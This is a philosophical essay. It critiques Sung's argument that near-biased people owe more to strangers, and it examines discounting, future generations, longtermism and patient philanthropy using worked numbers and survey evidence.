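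The defence also doesn't extend to other people. A father isn't connected in this way to his daughter's near or distant future, so weakening connections give him no reason to prefer one to the other. In a footnote, Sung mentions Todd Karhu, who bases future bias on people's special concern for themselves. Karhu (2022) says an advantage of this account is that it explains why people tend to be future-biased about their own lives but not about other people's. Sung again replies that we should adopt the preferences of the people we care about. But the daughter's reason for caring less about herself at seventy depends on her relation to her own future, and her father doesn't have that relation to it.

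### Giving up the bias or giving more

Sung thinks near-biased people must either drop the bias or give more. If so, an impatient saver can reduce what they owe strangers by learning to care more about their own retirement. Suppose they are morally permitted to count their present well-being ten times as heavily as a stranger's. Cutting their near bias from 5 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent raises the weight they may give their well-being in thirty years from about 2.3 times a stranger's to about 4.8 times. They may then refuse sacrifices that were previously required, even though the strangers are no better off.

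If imagining old age makes people more willing to save for it, they can weaken their near bias, though giving it up completely may be as hard as Sung suspects.

An irrational attitude also seems a poor basis for a larger duty. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the pain hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone. By Sung's reasoning, he must either lose this indifference or be more willing than the rest of us to suffer on Tuesdays for the sake of strangers. It seems more plausible that he owes strangers the same as everyone else does.

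Sung is right that he can't honestly refuse on Monday by saying how much he dreads Tuesday. Similarly, a near-biased person gives a bad excuse if they say they need the money for a retirement they barely care about. But someone can be permitted to refuse even if their excuse is bad.

### Uncertainty about the future

Sung also argues that uncertainty about the future makes discounting rational in practice, since people may die tomorrow or the world might end in fifty years. But a temporally neutral person would discount for this uncertainty too, so the argument can't show that near bias is rational.

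The resulting discount is also probably too small for Sung's purposes. Suppose a thirty-year-old has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of dying or otherwise losing the benefit of their savings. They then have about an 80 per cent chance of enjoying the money at seventy-five. If they may count themselves ten times as heavily as a stranger, uncertainty reduces that weight only to eight times by then, and at this rate the crossover point is about 460 years away. For the crossover to come at seventy-five, they would need a 90 per cent chance of never benefiting from the money. Uncertainty can even be a reason to save more, since nobody knows how long they will live or how much care they will need.

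Uncertainty gives donors a good reason to help strangers soon. A severely malnourished child may not survive until next year, so even a donor who gives equal weight to every year of the child's life should prefer to pay for treatment now.

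## What the argument implies for people not yet born

The money Sung wants people to take out of their savings could relieve suffering today or pay for benefits that arrive decades later. Sung discusses this choice in two footnotes. In one, she says her argument gives donors reason to prefer charities that relieve present suffering over those, such as education charities, that benefit recipients much later in their lives. In the other, she says it may imply that we should reject patient philanthropy, the view that people should invest their money and donate it later. In both cases, she allows that a large enough later benefit can justify the delay.

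Neither footnote mentions people who don't exist yet. Suppose one donor pays for a six-year-old's schooling, which will raise her wages in forty years, and another invests money that will go in forty years to a child who is then five. The delay is the same, but only the schoolgirl is alive now. Whether the timing of a benefit within someone's life matters is a separate question from whether it matters that the person hasn't been born yet. A donor could give less weight to the schoolgirl's middle age than to her childhood and still give full weight to everyone born later.

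The two questions are easy to confuse because many people who will be alive in 2100 have already been born. The economist John Quiggin calls the phrase "future generations" misleading in *"Future generations" are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012).

### Two kinds of near-biased donor

Sung does not apply her argument to the unborn, so what follows is an inference from her premises. Suppose again that donors may count their own well-being ten times as heavily as a stranger's and discount their own future well-being at 5 per cent a year. Their well-being in 30 years then counts about 2.3 times as much as a stranger's today. What donors owe to people at later dates depends on whether the donors are near-biased only about themselves or about everyone. The table shows how large a stranger's benefit must be, as a multiple of the donor's loss in 30 years, before the donor has to accept that loss.

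| When the stranger benefits | Donor near-biased only about themselves | Donor near-biased about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| In 30 years | 2.3 | 10 |
| In 60 years | 2.3 | 43 |
| In 100 years | 2.3 | 304 |

A donor who is near-biased only about themselves gives no weight to when a stranger benefits. Someone born in the next century therefore has as strong a claim on the donor's pension as a child who is hungry today. A longtermist could accept this version of Sung's argument and use it to ask the donor to give the money to future people.

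For a donor who is near-biased about everyone, a benefit 100 years away counts only about 1/131 as much as the same benefit today. If the donor's loss and the stranger's benefit come at the same time, the two discounts cancel and the exchange rate stays at 10 to 1, as it would for someone with no near bias. So near bias adds to this donor's duties only when the stranger benefits before the donor loses, and it weakens them when the benefit comes after the loss.

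The 5 per cent rate is only an illustration. In *Social bias, not time bias*, Greene (2024) cites a review in which experimental estimates of people's yearly discount rate ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity.

### Adopting the preferences of the unborn

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that people should be near-biased on behalf of strangers. Sung argues that they should because caring about people means adopting their preferences. This is somewhat persuasive in the schoolgirl's case, since she may well care more about being hungry today than about her wages at forty-six.

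The argument has much less force for someone who will be born in 2100, because she has no preferences yet for a donor to adopt. Once she has them, she will probably be near-biased from her own point in time, so in 2130 she will care more about her pain that year than about her pain in 2160. A donor who adopted that preference would give more weight to her pain in 2130 than to her pain in 2160. But the donor would have no reason to give her pain in 2130 less weight than someone else's pain today, since hers will be present to her when it happens. Adopting other people's preferences could therefore justify discounting the later years of a person's life, but not discounting a whole life because it starts later.

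Sung also appeals to how vividly we imagine a person's present condition. This might seem to favour the living, since the unborn have no present condition to imagine. But Coleman and DeSteno's experiments in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* suggest that people feel less for future sufferers partly because of a failure of imagination.

In their first experiment, 399 people read about a woman named Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either in 2022 or in 2047. Readers of the later version felt less distress, although they did not expect her to be in significantly less pain. In another experiment, Mary had trouble breathing, either in the present or 200 years from now. Some readers of the future version were given 30 seconds to imagine her expression and the sounds she made, and their empathy rose to about the level people felt for the present-day Mary. If, as Sung suggests, vivid imagination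 is the test of proper concern, then people's lower concern for future people fails that test.

Greene gives another reason to doubt that near bias extends past our own lives. The bias seems to depend on having to wait. Someone might choose one cookie now over two in ten hours, but the single cookie would lose most of its appeal if they were about to spend those ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber and the wait would feel like a few seconds. Nobody will experience the wait between their own death and a benefit in 2150. This is a thought experiment, not data, but it casts doubt on taking a discount rate from people's impatience about their own pleasures and applying it over a century.

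### Arguments about later people

Lloyd quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting pure time preference between people. The usual argument is that a person's date of birth, like their race or gender, is not morally relevant. Critics of discounting also argue that if a stranger's pain matters no less because it is a thousand miles away, it is hard to see why it should matter less because it is a hundred years away.

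Longtermists add an argument from numbers. In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which Lloyd quotes, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that at least a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) people are still to come. One way to reach this figure is to assume 10 billion people per century and a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts another billion years:

$$0.01 \times 10^{7}\ \text{centuries} \times 10^{10}\ \text{people per century} = 10^{15}.$$

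If each of these people counts as much as someone alive today, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism therefore seems to require us to improve the long-run future before helping people who are badly off now. A utilitarian would not need Sung's argument, since utilitarians already don't allow people to favour themselves. But someone who does favour themselves, is near-biased only about their own life and accepts these numbers could have a duty to give away part of their pension, and the money would probably go towards improving the long-run future rather than to malnourished children.

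Lloyd, who thinks that closeness in time strengthens our duties, imagines someone trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles, only one of which she can deactivate. The smaller missile will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town five days from now, and the larger will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town seventy years from now. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should stop the smaller one.

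This choice is compatible with a very small discount rate, since preferring to save 5,000 lives now over 6,000 in seventy years requires only about 0.26 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, the second town would need more than 150,000 inhabitants to have the stronger claim, and far fewer people might then choose to save the first. Some may also suspect, despite what the example stipulates, that residents with seventy years' warning would find a way to save themselves.

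Lloyd explains why nearness in time should matter by pointing to the events a person can still influence. People acting today and next week can influence almost all the same future events, but someone acting in seventy years cannot influence anything that happens before then. Lloyd thinks people who can influence more of the same events share a moral burden, and that this creates special obligations, as friendship does.

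Lloyd acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't apply to those who have no moral duties of their own, which makes it a poor fit for Sung's argument. A malnourished two-year-old is not a moral agent, so on this reasoning, being alive today gives the child no extra claim to help.

Lloyd also rejects a constant discount rate, because under any such rate, saving one person today counts for more than saving a billion people far enough in the future. At 5 per cent, this happens after about 425 years. He proposes that the weight we give to future people should fall with their distance in time but level off above zero, so that even the most distant people still count morally.

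Lloyd's answer to longtermists depends on the level at which the discount levels off. On the most favourable estimate he quotes, a donor with $3,500 could either save one life now through malaria prevention or add 500 expected future lives by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. The donor should choose malaria prevention if the discount levels off somewhat below 1/500, and Lloyd finds a level that low reasonably plausible. But the bunker case supports a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, so readers who share his intuition about it could still reject a ratio of 500 to 1.

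Another defence of discounting appeals to family ties. If parents may favour their children over strangers, perhaps each generation may favour its children and grandchildren over more remote descendants. The economist Nicholas Stern described this as the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some ...", where δ is the rate of pure time preference (quoted in Andreas Mogensen's talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*). Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, answers some of Parfit's objections to the idea but identifies several limitations, which he argues largely disappear when the decision concerns the whole global community, as with climate policy.

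Sung's donor is an individual, so the limitations remain. A British donor is no more closely related to a hungry child in Nigeria today than to one born there in 2100. If the donor has children, their great-grandchildren may be alive in 2100, and family ties would give the donor a reason to favour those descendants over strangers alive today.

Other defences depend on the fact that future people don't exist yet. Lloyd summarises an argument by Duncan Purves that the later someone will live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy in question. If their life is worth living, they have some reason to be glad of the policy, even if it also burdens them. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek also cite this kind of contingency, along with equality and special duties, as a reason to think that concern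 for well-being should fall over time. However, Purves's argument is about imposing burdens, while Sung's is about giving aid.

Greene thinks the debate is about the wrong kind of distance. He argues that people who care less about future generations are probably responding to social distance (how close they feel to someone) rather than distance in time. He adapts an example in which a person must die today because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Cleopatra might put her dessert before a stranger's life, but it's hard to believe she would care whether the stranger lived in 1522 or 2022, while she might care much more whether the stranger was a queen.

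If Greene is right, people's indifference to the unborn is a form of partiality, and the limit on partiality that Sung relies on would apply to it. An unborn stranger might seem somewhat more remote than a living one, but the difference would not keep growing by 5 per cent a year.

### Investing now to give later

Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, explains why impartiality between present and future people seems to favour waiting to donate. On this view, preventing a death later is as important as preventing one now. If money grows or aid gets cheaper in the meantime, and there will still be people whom cheap aid could save, a donor who waits can save more people. Moller sets out this argument without endorsing it.

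The two cases above make Sung's exception for high returns more precise. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation can pay to treat more than four times as many malnourished children in 30 years, if the real cost of treatment stays the same. A donor who discounts everyone's future at 5 per cent a year values those later treatments exactly as much as the smaller number today, so only a higher return would justify waiting. A donor who is near-biased only about themselves should wait if the real return is above zero, unless there is some other reason not to.

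Several considerations might favor helping now rather than later. Saving people now may make their society richer and so help later generations, though Moller thinks this effect is uncertain. Easily preventable deaths may become rare within a few centuries, and a trust set up for the distant future may never pay out to anyone in need. These are good reasons not to wait forever, but they don't show that a delay of 20 or 30 years is a mistake.

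Moller also points out that waiting can suit the donor, who could buy a mansion that is likely to rise in value, live in it for 30 years and then leave it to charity. Sung's savers could similarly keep their retirement fund in case they need it and leave whatever remains to famine relief. If they are near-biased only about themselves, Sung can't object that the recipients will benefit too late.

Most people would still feel that it is more urgent to save those who are dying now. Moller suspects that this feeling explains much of the resistance to his argument. He warns that the more firmly we believe present lives have a more urgent claim, the harder it becomes to explain why we should leave resources for future generations. Sung would face the same difficulty if she rejected patient philanthropy by arguing that everyone's later well-being matters less.

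### What people say and do about future lives

Philosophers who reject discounting often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd describes in detail. Sixty-four per cent of respondents said a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. In another question, 80 per cent preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the current generation and none in the next two.

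Lloyd argues that neither answer counts against his view. People can think two deaths are equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, much as they might feel a stronger duty to save a friend. Those who chose the even split may have wanted equality between generations.

He also finds signs of discounting in Frederick's other results. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years' time to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. In another question, 54 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, even though this saved ten fewer people in total. Frederick worried that such questions might lead respondents to think future lives should count for less, and that respondents might doubt whether the later lives would be saved.

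Even taken at face value, the 324 implies a discount of only about 1.2 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, the answer would have been about 13,000.

Other surveys suggest steeper discounting. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 5,095 Americans, which found that people could value one life saved today above ten saved in the future when the later rescue was also less certain. Coleman and DeSteno asked 672 people whether they would rather treat three people for a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years, and on average respondents leaned towards treating the three. They may have assumed that medicine would improve by then, or that somebody else would treat the 300.

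When real money was involved, the gap was much smaller. Coleman and DeSteno offered 2,448 people the chance to give some of a possible $20 bonus to an air-pollution charity, and carried out the choices of five of them. Half read that the charity helped people suffering today, and gave $10.50 on average. The others read that it helped people 200 years from now, and gave $9.89. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit 200 years away would count about 1/17,000 as much as one today. We can't infer people's actual discount rate from these donations, because each person saw only one version and many may have split the money roughly in half. Still, people who cared almost nothing about the distant future probably wouldn't have given so much.

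An experiment with shorter delays suggests that people favour the present but do not discount steadily after that. In Hagenbach and Saucet (2026), *Intertemporal Universalism*, participants with no money of their own at stake divided a sum between two strangers. They gave more to strangers who took part or received payment that day than to those who would do so 6, 12 or 24 months later. When both strangers' dates were in the future, the difference mostly disappeared. Participants also felt closer to strangers in the present, which fits Greene's view that social distance is what matters.

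The *Pre-analysis plan* by Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) reports a small pilot that suggests how large the effect is. Fifty-three participants split money evenly between two strangers when both strangers took part and were paid that day. When one stranger would instead take part and be paid later, these participants gave the present stranger about 58 per cent on average. All the strangers were already alive, so the experiment is about delay, not about people who don't exist yet.

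If people's attitudes to future generations came from their own near bias, impatient people should care less about policies that help those generations. Lloyd cites two studies that found otherwise. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people who were more impatient in their private choices discounted the later effects of public policy less. Bechtel and colleagues (2019), using a different measure of impatience, found no correlation between impatience and support for four future-oriented policies.

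A much larger study found contrary evidence. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) tested 5,801 students at 35 universities in 12 countries. Students who discounted their own future rewards less also showed more concern for future generations, but how much they discounted rewards to socially distant people was a better predictor of that concern. So personal impatience may be somewhat related to concern for future people, but it seems a poor guide to how much anyone discounts their well-being.

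This makes it plausible that many people fall between the two columns of the table, discounting their own future steeply and other people's only mildly. Suppose someone discounts their own well-being at 5 per cent a year and strangers' well-being at the 1.2 per cent implied by Frederick's median answer. They would have to accept a loss in 30 years if it brought a stranger a benefit at least 7.5 times as large in 100 years. They would have to accept the same loss today for a stranger alive now only if the benefit were at least ten times as large.
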